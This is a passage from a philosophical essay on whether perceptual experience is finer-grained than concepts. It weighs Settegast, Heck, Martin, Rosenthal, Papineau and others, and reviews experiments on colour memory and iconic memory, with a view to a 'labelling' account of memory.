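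Later conceptualists have given up parts of McDowell's reply. In *Does Perception Outstrip Our Concepts in Fineness of Grain?*, Connolly does not rely on demonstrative concepts. Connolly holds that having a concept of a shade means being able to classify things consistently as having that shade, and that the visual system does this classifying before the person becomes conscious of the colour. On this view, the woman has a concept of every shade she experiences. Connolly accepts that a machine that sorts red things from other things also has concepts by this standard.

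This saves conceptualism by changing its subject. The woman's visual system may classify the left-hand chip as red27, but that does not let her combine RED27 with other concepts or think about the shade when she is on the bus. Whether concepts are enough for thinking depends on these abilities, which Connolly's concepts need not provide.

Settegast (2023), in *Fineness of grain and the hylomorphism of experience*, instead denies premise 2's assumption that every difference in how things look is a difference in what experience represents. Settegast separates the sensory character of an experience from its content. When someone watches a magpie hop about, the colours and sounds keep changing, but the person sees one magpie throughout. The concept MAGPIE provides both the pattern that holds these changing impressions together and the content of the experience. Conversely, the content can change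 while the sensory character stays the same, as when people see the same drawing as a duck or as a rabbit.

This deals with several of the objections at once. The sunlit and shaded parts of the wall differ in sensory character, but the viewer takes both to be white. Chip B can fall under one concept at one time and a different one at another, as the duck-rabbit drawing does. If the woman needs to tell the two reds apart, she can form a new concept for one of them, and her experience then gains new content.

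Settegast also drops the re-identification condition for shades seen at different times. If people can learn to repeat an act of grouping things under a concept, there must be a first such act, and it must already have the structure that later acts would repeat. The first act can therefore involve a concept even if the person never manages to repeat it. The person may still work out later which shade it was, for example by remembering that it was first on the right in the second row of a sample board.

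Settegast concedes that the sensory side of experience is always more detailed than the concepts that organise it. Conceptualists and their opponents can then agree that the mug's colour looked more specific than the concept RED, but disagree about whether the extra detail represents anything. That disagreement matters in the theory of knowledge but less for labelling, because a label can distinguish one memory from another without representing anything, just as a dab of paint on a suitcase helps its owner find it without describing its contents.

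### A different state or a different content

In a 2000 paper, the philosopher Richard Heck named the two positions on where the non-conceptual element lies. The *state view* is only that believing something requires concepts that seeing it does not. On the *content view*, perceptual states have a different kind of content from beliefs. Suppose the woman's experience represents the left-hand chip as red27. She lacks the concept RED27, so the state view is true of her. But a colour expert might believe that the chip is red27, and nothing so far shows that this belief has a different kind of content from her experience.

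Heck points out in *Are There Different Kinds of Content?* (2007) that fineness of grain supports only the state view. Kelly's example of the two chips supports no more than that, because it involves a person who sees a shade without having the concept. The same is true of Peacocke's example of two people looking at the scarf and Peacocke's argument about learning. A child who learns the concept PYRAMID by looking at pyramids must be able to see their shape before having the concept, or there would be nothing to learn from. This is again a claim about what a person needs in order to see something. Kelly's argument about the wall in sunlight would support more than the state view if it worked, since Kelly concludes that concepts cannot fully specify such experiences, whoever has them.

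People often say that a thousand words could not describe what they see. Speaks observes that this would show only that perception contains more information than a belief, and that the information could still be of the same kind.

Heck's other argument for the content view starts with the structure of beliefs. Someone who can think that the mug is red and that the scarf is blue can normally also think that the mug is blue and that the scarf is red. Evans called this the generality constraint. Heck thinks it holds because each thought uses separate abilities, such as thinking of the mug and thinking of something as red. Beliefs therefore have parts that people can recombine. People can also negate a belief or join two beliefs with "or".

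Heck considers the mental map that people use to find their way around Boston. No map is the negation of that map, and no map represents that either Heck's map or Heck's wife's map is right. A written description could list everything on the map, but it would have to do so in some order, and the map has no such order. Heck argues that visual experience resembles a map in these respects. The woman can believe that the mug is not red, but to see it as not red she would have to see it as some other particular colour.

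Heck's argument depends on how freely people can recombine concepts in thought. If they cannot do so freely, or if the parts of a visual scene can also be recombined to some extent, the contrast between thought and perception is less sharp. Others doubt that the two views are separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by José Luis Bermúdez that the state view is hard to explain by itself. If seeing and believing have the same kind of content, it is puzzling that only believing requires concepts. A difference in content would be the natural explanation.

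The labelling hypothesis is compatible with either view. The woman's memory may contain detail she has no concept for, whether or not that detail differs in kind from what she believes. The more important question is whether she still has the detail when she thinks about the mug.

### Mary's dice

Martin (1992), in *Perception, Concepts, and Memory*, gave an argument about this later stage. As Speaks retells it, a girl called Mary plays a game with two dice, one with eight sides and one with twelve. She pays no attention to the difference and treats all dice with more than six sides as the same. She has no concept of a dodecahedron, a solid with twelve flat faces. Later she acquires the concept, thinks back to the game, and realises that one of the dice was a dodecahedron.

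Martin's reasoning runs as follows:

1. When Mary played the game, she lacked the concept DODECAHEDRON.
2. She later acquired the concept and correctly judged, from memory, that one die had been a dodecahedron.
3. If she could judge this by remembering her experience, the experience must have represented the die as a dodecahedron.
4. So her experience represented something for which she had no concept at the time.

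If this is right, it establishes the state view, as fineness of grain does, but we also learn more about thinking from it. The woman with the paint chips only has to notice a difference between two things in front of her, whereas Mary makes a judgement about a die that is no longer there. Her old concept cannot have been enough for that judgement, because it covered both dice equally. Something about how the die looked must have lasted and affected her conclusion. The labelling hypothesis requires the same of the mug's appearance.

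Speaks objects to step 3 with a case about Latin. He remembers a school plaque with the words *Ad majorem dei gloriam*, which he could not read at the time. After learning some Latin, he recalled the plaque and understood that the words referred to the greater glory of God. Nobody would conclude that his original experience represented this meaning, because he worked it out from the remembered words and the Latin he later learnt. Mary may likewise have remembered the die and used her new concept to work out what sort of solid it was.

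This is a good objection to Martin's conclusion about the content of the original experience, but a weaker one to the point about memory. To translate the plaque, Speaks had to remember its words, not just that it was in Latin. Mary, too, could not have told which of the two solids the die was if she had remembered only that it had many sides.

Speaks's case differs from Mary's because he already had concepts for the letters on the plaque, so his memory of them could have been entirely conceptual. But a conceptualist could also explain Mary's memory in conceptual terms. She may have had the concepts FLAT, FACE and FIVE-SIDED, noticed that the die had five-sided faces, and drawn the conclusion years later. Or she may have thought of the die's shape as THAT SHAPE and kept this demonstrative concept. Either way, detail beyond her general concept of a many-sided die lasted and affected her judgement,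 but the detail was conceptual. To rule this out, Martin would need a case in which the person had no concept, general or demonstrative, for the features that mattered.

Mary is also invented. Her story is believable, but a real person in her position might remember only that one die was rounder than the other, then learn that twelve-sided dice are common in games and infer the rest. Their judgement would be correct even though they remembered very little of how the die looked. An experimenter could test for this by checking what people can remember when general knowledge doesn't help.

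### Detail that reasoning can use

McDowell would say that detail without concepts cannot give anyone a reason for a belief. Peacocke answers with a figure that people can see either as a square or as a regular diamond. It is rational to judge that the figure is a square when one sees it as symmetrical about lines through the middles of its sides, and that it is a diamond when one sees it as symmetrical about lines through its corners. The shape is the same, so the way a person sees it affects which judgement is reasonable. Peacocke adds that people can examine such reasons by asking whether something's looking *that way* is a reason to call it square.

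Heck describes someone who remembers the layout of Boston as a mental map. This person goes to a spot where the map shows one building and finds another. The sensible response is to correct the map, which changes the first building's position on it relative to many others. Heck sees no reason to deny that this change is rational, although the map is not made of concepts.

Both examples suggest that reasoning can use non-conceptual information, but neither shows that a person has to feel it. Heck's account of the map does not depend on what it is like to have one. Peacocke does hold that the way a figure looks is part of what the experience is like, and that this is how it can entitle someone to a judgement. But when someone switches from seeing a square to seeing a diamond, the symmetry that the visual system picks out presumably changes along with the look, so we cannot tell from the example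 which of the two leads to the new judgement. Mary, likewise, could have reached her conclusion if her brain had stored the shape of the die's faces without her ever picturing them.

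## How one mental state could combine concepts and qualities

When a doorbell rings, a person at home thinks that someone is at the door. The sound causes the thought but is not part of it. Seeing a mug might work the same way. The woman at the table has a detailed experience, which causes a separate thought, made up only of concepts, that there is a red mug in front of her. Philosophers such as Fred Dretske and Christopher Hill have defended views of this kind. If they are right, the concepts and qualities are in two separate states, and what she infers about the mug depends only on the thought.

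Dessalles and Zalla hold that concepts and qualities belong to one state, so they need a closer connection between the two than this. Other philosophers and psychologists have tried to explain how one state could combine them.

### Qualities that represent

In *Perception, Qualities, and Concepts*, the philosophers Berger and Rosenthal distinguish seeing a colour or shape from seeing something as a thing of a certain kind. To see a patch of red, the woman needs only a mental quality, which is a property of her perceptual state and not of the mug. To see the thing as a mug, she needs mental qualities together with the concept MUG, the same concept she uses on the bus. They think mental qualities can also occur unconsciously, so "mental quality" is a broader term than "phenomenal quality", and their hybrid states need not be felt.

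Quality-space theories identify a mental quality by what it allows a person to tell apart. Rosenthal (2023), in *Qualities and Consciousness*, starts with just noticeable differences. Two stimuli are just noticeably different if a person can tell them apart but couldn't if they were any more alike. One can use many such measurements to build a quality space, an ordering that places each colour relative to all the others. The dimensions of the colour space are hue, saturation and brightness.

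Suppose that the mug's red is 3 just noticeable steps from the red of the scarf and 4 steps from the red of the pinker mug. If the scarf and the pinker mug are 7 steps apart, the three colours fit on a line, with the mug's red between the other two. If they are 5 steps apart, the colours don't fit on any line. They form a right-angled triangle, because 3² + 4² = 5², so the space needs a second dimension. Perhaps the scarf differs from the mug only in brightness, and the pinker mug only in hue. With enough distances like these, one can give the mug's red a place without describing how it looks. (The example assumes that steps are equal and that one can add them up, which is a simplification.)

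This method also handles the three paint chips, where the woman could tell A from C but could not tell B from either. Rosenthal refers to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who counted two colours as different if a third colour matches one but not the other. Chip C matches B but not A, so A and B have different places in the space even though she cannot tell them apart directly.

One difficulty is that a triangle and its mirror image have the same distances between their corners. Similarly, if colour space were perfectly symmetrical, two people's reds and greens could be swapped without any difference in what they could tell apart. Berger and Rosenthal see no serious reason to think such an undetectable swap could happen. In their view, the mental quality of a shade of red just is the property that lets someone distinguish that shade from others, so it also represents the shade. It is accurate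 only if an instance of that shade caused it. *The Multiple Contents of Experience* takes a different view, which comes from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. It also divides experience into two components, but holds that what an experience represents does not determine its phenomenal character.

Berger and Rosenthal hold that mental qualities do not represent in the way that concepts do. Concepts can make up a whole thought, which is true or false, whereas a mental quality is more like a single word. They therefore call the step from a quality to a concept "quasi-inferential" rather than strictly an inference. For example, the right combination of colour and shape qualities reliably disposes someone to think that there is a mug in front of her.

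When she infers that the mug will break if she drops it, she relies on the concept MUG and not on the exact shade of red, although other qualities led her to apply MUG. Qualities can also make a concept harder to give up. A pile of laundry may keep looking like a horse to someone who knows there is no horse in the room. According to Berger and Rosenthal, this happens because the qualities keep supporting the concept HORSE, and a contrary belief has to counteract that support.

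They reject the suggestion that the concept belongs to a separate belief, because the qualities so tightly determine which concept a person applies. But a cause can tightly determine its effect without the two forming a single state, as the temperature of a room determines the reading on a good thermometer. They also cite an experiment by Arend and Reeves on colour constancy, the tendency of a surface to keep the same apparent colour under different lights. People assessed constancy faster and more accurately when asked about the colour of a piece of paper than when asked only about the colour. This suggests that it matters whether people think of a colour as belonging to an object, but a separate thought about the paper could have the same effect.

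Even if Berger and Rosenthal are right, their account supports only part of Dessalles and Zalla's view. Berger and Rosenthal hold that perceiving always involves mental qualities but ordinary thinking does not. On their account, the woman is in a hybrid state at the table, and perhaps also when she pictures the mug, but not when she merely thinks about it on the bus.

### How much of the space matters

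If a quality depends on its place among other qualities, those others might affect how it feels. In *Quality space computations for consciousness*, Fleming and Shea (2024) distinguish two versions of this idea. In the modest version, people experience relations only between qualities they are experiencing. The woman might experience the mug as redder than the saucer beside it, but colours she is not seeing would make no difference. Fleming and Shea compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury stands at one level without representing any of the others.

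In the stronger version, the whole space affects each experience in it. An experience is like the blue dot on a phone's map, which shows where someone is in relation to everything else on the screen. On this view, the mug's red would look different to the woman if she had never been able to see blue or green, and a creature that could only ever experience one kind of flash would not experience it as having any particular colour.

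To test the stronger version, researchers would have to change the rest of the space while keeping the brain activity for one colour exactly the same, and see whether that colour looked different. Nobody has done quite this, but Song and colleagues trained people in a way designed to strengthen the connections between two points in the visual field, and found that the apparent distance between other, untrained points changed too. Fleming and Shea find this intriguing, but the training may also have changed activity at the untrained points, in which case the modest version could explain the result.

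There is better evidence that the brain contains something like a quality space. Researchers can use activity in either V1 or V4, two areas of the visual cortex, to work out which colour someone is seeing. However, only the activity in V4 reflects how similar the colours look. A brain area can therefore contain information about colours without ordering them the way people experience them.

Fleming and Shea ask how existing theories of consciousness could make room for quality spaces, rather than proposing a single computation that produces conscious qualities. These theories differ on whether the brain has to copy sensory detail into a further state before the detail becomes conscious, and this matters for hybrid states. According to some of them, the detail can stay in the sensory areas while another process makes it available. That would suit von der Malsburg's idea that details remain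 in lower areas, since a thought about the mug could then use its exact shade without containing a copy.

The prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and reasoning, seems to stretch or compress differences along a sensory dimension depending on whether they matter for the task. Sensory areas do not do this. While the woman considers whether the mug would fit on a shelf, her prefrontal cortex might preserve differences in size and flatten differences in colour. She would then be reasoning with only part of the mug's perceptual label.

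### Quoting an experience

The sentence "'Mug' has three letters" contains the word it is about. In 2002 the philosopher David Papineau proposed that people can think about their experiences in a similar way. Such a thought would include a term of the form *the experience: —*, with the gap filled by either a current experience or an imagined version of one. Phenomenal concepts are the concepts people use to think about experiences in terms of what they are like.

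This would be a true hybrid. The thought would be about a different experience if a different look filled the gap, and it would be incomplete if nothing did.

A quoted experience could also take part in inference, though in a limited way. From "'Mug' has three letters" it follows that some word has three letters. This step does not depend on which word is quoted, but one has to look at the word and count its letters to find out whether the sentence is true. Similarly, the woman might reason that the mug looked darker than the scarf, so the two do not match. The logic would be the same for any two looks, but she may need to compare these two to know that her premise is true. In an example Papineau adapts from the philosopher Michael Tye, someone who wonders whether England's one-day cricket strip is darker than India's can imagine both colours and compare them.

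Papineau later gave up the quotational model. In *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, he asks where the general concept EXPERIENCE in *the experience: —* comes from. If people form it by noticing what particular experiences have in common, they must already be able to think about those experiences, which is what the model was supposed to explain. If it comes from everyday psychology, it presumably includes the idea that experiences affect behaviour. It would then be contradictory to say that an experience has no effects, and Papineau does not think it is.

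In the new account, people store sensory templates. Someone who sees a bird in the garden forms a template, which becomes active again when they see or imagine the bird. The kind of information they attach to the template determines what it refers to. It refers to one particular bird if they attach information such as a missing claw, and to a species if they attach information such as a diet of seeds. If they attach facts such as "it stops when I close my eyes" or "it goes fuzzy when I am tired", the template refers to the experience of seeing the bird. Thinking about the experience in this way involves having or imagining it.

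The woman could use such a template to think about the mug itself as well as how it looks, which makes this account more useful for labelling than the quotational one. But on Papineau's account, she can transfer what she knows about the mug to a non-sensory file and then think "That mug must have been expensive" without seeing or picturing it. Papineau also accepts that a template refers to an experience because of its function, not because of how it feels. A state that felt different, or had no feel at all, could refer to the same experience if it had the same function.

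Balog (2012), in *Acquaintance and the Mind-Body Problem*, argues that when someone thinks about a pain they are having now, the pain can be part of the concept they use, so that they could not use this concept without being in pain. The philosopher Brian Loar, by contrast, seems to have thought that the concept is separate from the experience and tracks it causally. Balog objects that if they were separate, someone could apply the concept to a present pain while feeling no pain, which seems impossible.

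This applies only to what Balog calls direct phenomenal concepts, which people use for experiences they are currently having. A patient who tells the dentist "I am not in pain" uses an indirect concept, which contains no pain. The woman on the bus would also use an indirect concept to think about her earlier experience of the mug. Balog and Papineau concentrated on thoughts about experiences because they were trying to answer arguments that consciousness is not physical, but most thoughts about mugs are not about experiences.

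### A picture in the file

In *Sensory Representation and Cognitive Architecture*, Fazekas and Jakab think that concepts of experience are just like other concepts. They follow Jerry Fodor, who held that people think in a mental language. A concept is a simple symbol in this language, and it gets its meaning from its causal connection to what it stands for. Each symbol has a file with two slots, one for a typical appearance and one for abstract knowledge. The file for MUG might contain a picture-like memory of a mug and the information that mugs hold hot drinks, but neither is part of the concept.

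The quotational model requires that an experience can be part of a thought, much as a quoted word can be part of a sentence. The mind Fazekas and Jakab describe does not need this, because it has one symbol for the concept RED and another for the concept of an experience of red, and neither symbol contains an experience. In this mind, percepts and concepts are different kinds of representation that affect each other.

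They illustrate this with a purple Saint Bernard. When someone thinks of one, the symbols for PURPLE and SAINT BERNARD combine. Usually the appearances in the two files combine as well, so purple replaces the dog's brown and white. The woman could think of a blue mug in the same way. Fazekas and Jakab report Fodor's view, shared by the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, that reasoning uses only the symbols and that mental pictures merely accompany it.

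Yet they also say that imagination can provide knowledge, somewhat as inference does. Their example is Roger Shepard's experiments on mental rotation, in which people imagined turning an object and could then pick out a picture of an object with the same shape. If people find the answer by imagining the turn, the image does more than accompany their reasoning. Pylyshyn would reply that people use their tacit knowledge of how things look to simulate seeing the object turn.

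The file also helps explain why descriptions are sometimes not enough. Someone who has seen reds, blues and purples but never magenta could imagine it from the description "slightly bluish red, less bluish than purple". But someone who had only seen black, white and grey could not imagine red from any description. The appearance slot can therefore contain something that abstract knowledge cannot supply, even though the slot is only attached to the concept.

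### Concepts made from perception

In 1999 the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou proposed that people think with stored records of perception, which he called perceptual symbols, and so do not need a separate mental language. When someone looks at a mug, attention selects parts of the perceptual activity, such as the part for the handle, and the brain stores a record of them. Records from many mugs build up into what Barsalou called a simulator, which can partly re-enact seeing, holding or drinking from one. On this view, thinking about a mug means running such a simulation. The concept is itself made of perceptual material, so nothing has to join it to a perceptual part.

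A simulation can contribute directly to an inference. The woman might imagine the mug on the narrow shelf, find that the handle sticks out over the edge, and conclude that the mug will not fit. Negation is harder to explain, since nothing in a picture corresponds to "not". Barsalou proposed that a person thinks there is no red mug in the cupboard by simulating a cupboard with a red mug in it, comparing this with the actual cupboard and registering that they do not match. But registering a mismatch may not itself be perceptual, in which case some of the structure of thought has a non-perceptual source.

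Barsalou's theory weakens the division between concepts and perception, but it does not guarantee that thoughts contain the detail or the feeling that labels would need. Simulations are sketchy. If the woman attended to the mug's handle and ignored its gloss, her simulation would have no gloss. Barsalou also took perceptual symbols to be patterns of neural activity, which could be unconscious. Her concept MUG could therefore consist entirely of perceptual material even if she felt nothing when using it.

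### Does thinking need a felt format?

The philosopher Tom Clark argues that conscious thinking cannot do without felt qualities. Clark, in *Why Qualia Aren't Like Unicorns*, is replying to illusionists such as Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish. They hold that experiences only seem to have felt qualities, and that people who believe in such qualities are making a mistake, like someone who believes in unicorns. Clark's argument is roughly this:

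1. Concepts are abstract, so people can think with them or communicate them only in some concrete format, such as sounds, written marks or images.
2. The format cannot consist of further concepts, since those would need a format too.
3. In conscious thought, the only formats that people find are sensory qualities, such as the sounds of silent speech or the colours of a mental picture.
4. So sensory qualities are real, and conscious thought uses them as its format.

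The first two steps seem right, but they do not show that the format has to be felt. A printed sentence has a format, ink on paper, that involves no feeling. An illusionist can reply that the format of thought is brain activity, which people mistake for a felt quality. Fodor's mental language would be one such format. According to Fazekas and Jakab, people are never aware of its symbols, only of what is in the files. Clark objects that we cannot identify any other format when we examine our conscious experience, but we would not expect to find an unconscious format that way.

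Clark also argues that Frankish's own theory leaves room for qualities. As Clark describes it, Frankish holds that introspection produces a simplified model of a person's many reactions to something, and that this model seems to the person like a pure feel with no structure. Clark thinks this appearance is itself a felt quality. Frankish insists there is no feel, only a pattern of reactions that leads people to judge that there is one.

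Even if Clark is right, the qualities involved may be no use as labels. Suppose the woman on the bus silently says to herself "The mug was red". The felt format of her thought is the sound of English words, and Clark agrees that these sounds are only arbitrarily connected to what they mean. If she had thought the same thing in French, the sounds would have been different but the same conclusions would have followed. She cannot tell from the sound of "mug" which of two red mugs she saw. She might be able to tell from a mental picture, but only if it kept some of the mug's own detail.

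### Telling one state from two

One way to look for a hybrid is to keep the concepts fixed and change the quality. If the woman thinks "The mug is red", seeing a slightly pinker shade wouldn't change what she is thinking. But if she thinks "The scarf is THAT shade" while looking at the mug, a pinker shade would change her thought, because the scarf would have to be pinker for it to be true. So the experience helps determine what she is thinking, but it might still be outside the thought. Similarly, someone in a bakery who says "I'll have that one" has to point to show which cake they mean, but the pointing isn't part of the sentence.

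Papineau has a similar problem deciding whether a sensory template and a non-sensory file for the same bird amount to one concept or two. There is reason to count one if information passes so smoothly between them that the person always makes the same judgements with either, and two if some mental operations work differently with each. The same approach could help with counting mental states. If the concept MUG and the exact red belong to a single memory, people should tend to recall or forget them together, whereas with two linked memories they should more often recall one without the other.

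Suppose people see many coloured objects and later recall the kind of object 80 per cent of the time and its exact shade 50 per cent of the time. If the memories are independent, people should recall both 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent of the time. If they never recall the shade without the kind of object, they should recall both 50 per cent of the time. A result close to 50 per cent would fit a hybrid better, but attention could also produce it, since people who look carefully at an object are likely to remember both its kind and its shade. Even if researchers controlled for attention, two very strongly linked memories might be hard to distinguish from a single one.

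The labelling hypothesis does not require hybrid states, although Dessalles and Zalla thought it did, because a label can work without being part of what it labels. A file like the one Fazekas and Jakab describe could be enough, provided that the appearance in it is detailed enough and that later processes can access it.

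## Experiments on seeing and remembering fine differences

The look of the mug can help the woman on the bus only if it contains more detail than her concepts do and lasts until she needs it. Psychologists have tested how much detail people keep, mostly by showing them colours or letters for a moment and asking about them afterwards.

### Comparing shades and identifying them

People are much better at comparing colours than at identifying them. In 1951 Halsey and Chapanis showed people spectral hues one at a time and found that they could reliably identify only about a dozen, although people can distinguish well over a hundred side by side. The gap widens when colours also differ in lightness and saturation. Mandik's *Color-consciousness conceptualism* (2011) cites an estimate of ten million distinguishable colours, compared with eleven basic colour terms in English.

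Identifying a hue is hard because a person has to compare it with a set of learned standards. A fairer test of memory is to show one patch, take it away, and ask whether the next patch is the same shade. Tye's *Nonconceptual Content, Richness, and Fineness of Grain* reports that people do badly at this when the shades are minimally different, even after a very short gap. Tye concludes that ordinary people cannot recognise a specific shade, such as red27, just after seeing it.

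In 1995 the philosopher Diana Raffman used this gap to argue that experience is finer than thought. To recognise something as red, a person must remember what red looks like, and Raffman supposed that people store such information in lasting structures called schemas. Schemas are much coarser than sight, probably because our ancestors often had to recognise things quickly, and storing every distinguishable shade would have given them too much to search through. Thomas Metzinger named the experiences that are too fine for memory "Raffman qualia", as Roden notes in *Nature's Dark Domain*.

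Mandik sets out the argument using two similar blues, which a person can tell apart side by side but not when one follows the other:

1. When the person sees blue1 and then blue2, the two experiences differ in what they are like.
2. To have a concept of blue1, the person must be able to remember it when blue2 appears. Mandik calls this the memory constraint.
3. If conceptualism is true, a person who experiences blue1 in this way has a concept of it.
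4. The person cannot tell blue2 from blue1, so they have not remembered blue1.
5. So people can experience a shade without having a concept of it, and conceptualism is false.

The second premise resembles Kelly's re-identification condition and has a known counterexample. The philosopher Philippe Chuard imagined a woman with amnesia who can identify a triangle as a triangle but cannot remember having seen one before. Mandik accepts the example but thinks the argument can rely on the weaker, empirical claim that people tend to remember what they have conceptualised over a few seconds. For example, someone who sees red and then blue a second later knows the colour has changed.

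Mandik rejects the first premise instead. How a colour looks depends on its surroundings, so the same paint chip can look grey in one setting and bright yellow in another. Perhaps the two blues look different side by side, but each looks merely light blue alone. The person would then have forgotten nothing, because the extra detail was never in the experience. Mandik offers this only as a first approximation, and concedes that an experiment designed to rule out context effects would cause trouble for it. The proposal also implies, awkwardly, that people should not be able to reproduce a single patch from memory any more exactly than the concept LIGHT BLUE allows.

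### Sperling's letters

In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling found a way to measure what people retain before they have had time to report it. He showed them twelve letters, in three rows of four, for 50 milliseconds. When he asked for all the letters, people could report about four, though they typically felt they had seen all twelve.

Sperling then asked for only one row. A high, medium or low tone told people which row he wanted, but it sounded only after the letters had disappeared. People could now report at least three of the four letters in that row. They had no way to know in advance which row the tone would pick, so they must have been able to do about as well with any of them. The number of letters available when the tone sounded was therefore about

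3 letters × 3 rows = 9 letters.

An examiner reasons the same way when a student does well on a randomly chosen topic. If people had retained only four letters, spread evenly over the three rows, they would have reported an average of about 1.3 from the row the tone indicated. When Sperling delayed the tone, people reported fewer letters, and the advantage disappeared within about a second. Psychologists call this brief, large store iconic memory.

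*The Representation of Orientation Semantics in Visual Sensory Memory* points out that the multiplication assumes people treat all the rows alike. It also describes three experiments in which asking people to report only part of the display gave no advantage, and mentions several earlier failures to find one, so the effect does not appear with every kind of material.

Sperling's result concerns how many things people retain, not how finely they retain each one. Tye distinguishes these as richness and fineness of grain. Sperling's participants had concepts for all the letters but lacked time to apply them before the record faded, so a conceptualist could accept that people experienced all twelve letters.

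### Whether people experienced all the letters

Block thinks that people experienced all or nearly all the letter shapes, but that the system that makes information available for reasoning and report had room for only about four. He concludes that phenomenal consciousness "overflows" access consciousness.

Tye also holds that iconic memory is an experience, and cites two experiments as evidence. When Sperling followed the letters with a bright screen, people did worse, much as a bright room makes it harder to read projected text. Eriksen and Collins showed people two patterns of dots in succession that formed letters when combined. People could read the letters if the gap between the patterns was no more than about 300 milliseconds, and said that the letters popped out. These results suggest that the iconic record resembles ordinary seeing. But bright light could also disrupt an unconscious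 record, and the brain might combine the two patterns before the letters pop out.

Opponents of overflow accept that the brain retained information about nine or more letters but deny that people experienced them all in detail. On one view, people experience only a sketch of the display, such as rows of letter-like shapes, until the tone directs their attention to one row and its letters become conscious. Kim and Chong (2026), in *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, defend a version of this view, arguing that people can be aware of some features of a thing without others. Someone might see a letter's colour or rough form without seeing which letter it is. Phillips, in *Perception and Iconic Memory*, suggests instead that the tone affects how people experience the display, even though it sounds afterwards. There is independent evidence that later events can alter what people seem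 to have seen a moment before. Brown (2014), in *Consciousness doesn't overflow cognition*, answers the overflow argument on behalf of theories on which an experience is conscious only if the person has a thought-like representation of having it.

Phillips accepts that his explanation does not cover a related experiment by Landman and colleagues. They showed people several rectangles, then a blank screen, then the rectangles again, and asked whether a particular one had changed orientation. A cue during the blank interval helped people even when it came more than a second after the first display, which seems too late for the cue to alter the original experience. Phillips argues on other grounds that this experiment does not establish overflow either.

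Block's argument relies on people's feeling that they saw all the letters, but few researchers had asked about this carefully. In *Is the phenomenological overflow argument really supported by subjective reports?*, Cova, Gaillard and Kammerer repeated Sperling's and Landman's experiments and used questionnaires and interviews to find out what participants had experienced. The answers did not support overflow and fitted other interpretations better. This removes one of Block's reasons for believing in overflow, but he could reply that what people could access also limits how they describe a display that lasted a twentieth of a second.

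Other researchers have looked for evidence that does not depend on such descriptions. In a 2014 experiment by Bronfman and colleagues, people memorised letters from one row of a coloured display and could also judge whether the colours in the other rows were varied, apparently without remembering the letters any less well. But people can often judge the average or variety of a group without detailed information about its members, so they may not need to experience each colour to make this judgement. In *No watershed for overflow*, Phillips disputes that the experiment is compelling evidence for overflow. Vandenbroucke and colleagues compared how well people judge their own accuracy when they rely on iconic memory and when they rely on working memory, the smaller, longer-lasting store used to keep things in mind. They reported that people did about equally well in both cases.

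Comay, Solovey and Barttfeld (2025) developed that approach in *Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception*. They showed 101 people a ring of letters for 250 milliseconds, then named one of the letters either 250 milliseconds or eight seconds later. People clicked on where that letter had been and then rated their confidence. The researchers kept adjusting the number of letters so that everyone was right about half the time at both delays.

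People could cope with more letters at the short delay, as Sperling would have predicted, but their confidence predicted their accuracy less well, by about half a standard deviation. Comay and colleagues had reasoned that if people were as conscious of the additional letters as of those in working memory, they should judge their own accuracy equally well for both. They therefore count the result against the view that experience is rich.

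This is fairly weak evidence. The researchers acknowledge that eight seconds gave people time to reflect, which could have improved their confidence judgements without any difference in what they had experienced. People were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong at the short delay, though by a smaller margin, so they were not simply guessing.

In support of Block, *Experiencing without knowing?* (Amir, Assaf and colleagues, 2023) reports that people who had no access to a stimulus while it was present could later judge what it had been like. This resembles Block's example of the pneumatic drill. Critics can reply that people stored the information unconsciously and experienced it only when they thought back.

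The dispute remains open, but it matters less for labelling than one might expect. Suppose the woman briefly experiences every chip and scratch on the mug, but most of this detail disappears within a second without her ever having access to it. The lost detail cannot help her tell one memory from another, so labels have to come from the detail that lasts.

### A category and a particular shade

Bae, Olkkonen and colleagues (2015), in *Why Some Colors Appear More Memorable Than Others*, measured how well people remember a single colour. They used 180 hues, equal in lightness and saturation, spaced 2° apart around a circle. A coloured square appeared for 100 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for 900 milliseconds. People then clicked on the hue they remembered on a wheel of all 180. A second group did the same task with the square still in view. Two further groups named the hues and picked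 the best example of each basic colour, which let the researchers locate the boundaries and centre of each colour category.

People's answers drifted towards the centres of colour categories and away from the boundaries between them, so people tended to report a greenish blue as bluer than it was. The average drift was 2.8° with the square in view and 5.6° after the delay. The answers for a given hue were also more scattered after the delay. Their standard deviation rose from roughly 9° to roughly 13°, converting from the researchers' figures for precision.

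Only three people did the version with the delay, though each completed 3,600 trials. Eight different people did the other version. The statistical tests compared hues rather than people, so they provide little evidence about how much individuals vary. However, *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* also reports the main pattern, a larger bias after a delay than with the colour in view.

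Bae and colleagues explain the drift with a model that keeps two records of each colour. It works as follows:

1. The model receives a slightly inaccurate sample of the hue, because perception is noisy.
2. It records the particular hue of that sample, and also assigns the sample to a category such as BLUE. A hue near a boundary may count as BLUE on one occasion and GREEN on another.
3. Each record suggests a range of hues that the square might have been. The range is narrow for the particular hue and wide for the category.
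4. The model multiplies the two sets of probabilities together and draws its answer from the result.

A simplified example shows why memory increases the drift. Suppose that the true hue lies 20° from the centre of BLUE, and that the category gives a range with a standard deviation of 30°. While the square is in view, the record of the particular hue has a standard deviation of 10°. When two normal distributions are combined in this way, each is weighted in inverse proportion to the square of its standard deviation. The record of the hue therefore has 30² ÷ 10² = 9 times the weight of the category, and the average answer moves one tenth of the way to the centre, or 2°. After the delay, the standard deviation of the record rises to 15°. Its weight is now 30² ÷ 15² = 4 times that of the category, so the answer moves one fifth of the way, or 4°. The category's range is unchanged, but it has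 more influence because the record of the hue has become less exact.

The model's biases correlated with the participants' at 0.55 with the square in view and 0.65 after the delay. A version with only categories did less well, and a version with only particular hues had correlations close to zero. That near-zero result was almost inevitable, because the hue-only version treated all hues alike and couldn't predict which ones people would get wrong. The comparison with the category-only version is more informative, because it suggests that people had kept something of the particular shade.

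This looks much like a hybrid representation. There is a general component, which the colour shares with other blues, and a specific component, and both affect a single answer. If the woman remembers her mug in this way, its slightly orange red should drift towards a more typical red, and on the bus she might choose a scarf that is a little too plain. (Bae and colleagues did not test this directly, because hardly anyone called any of their hues red.)

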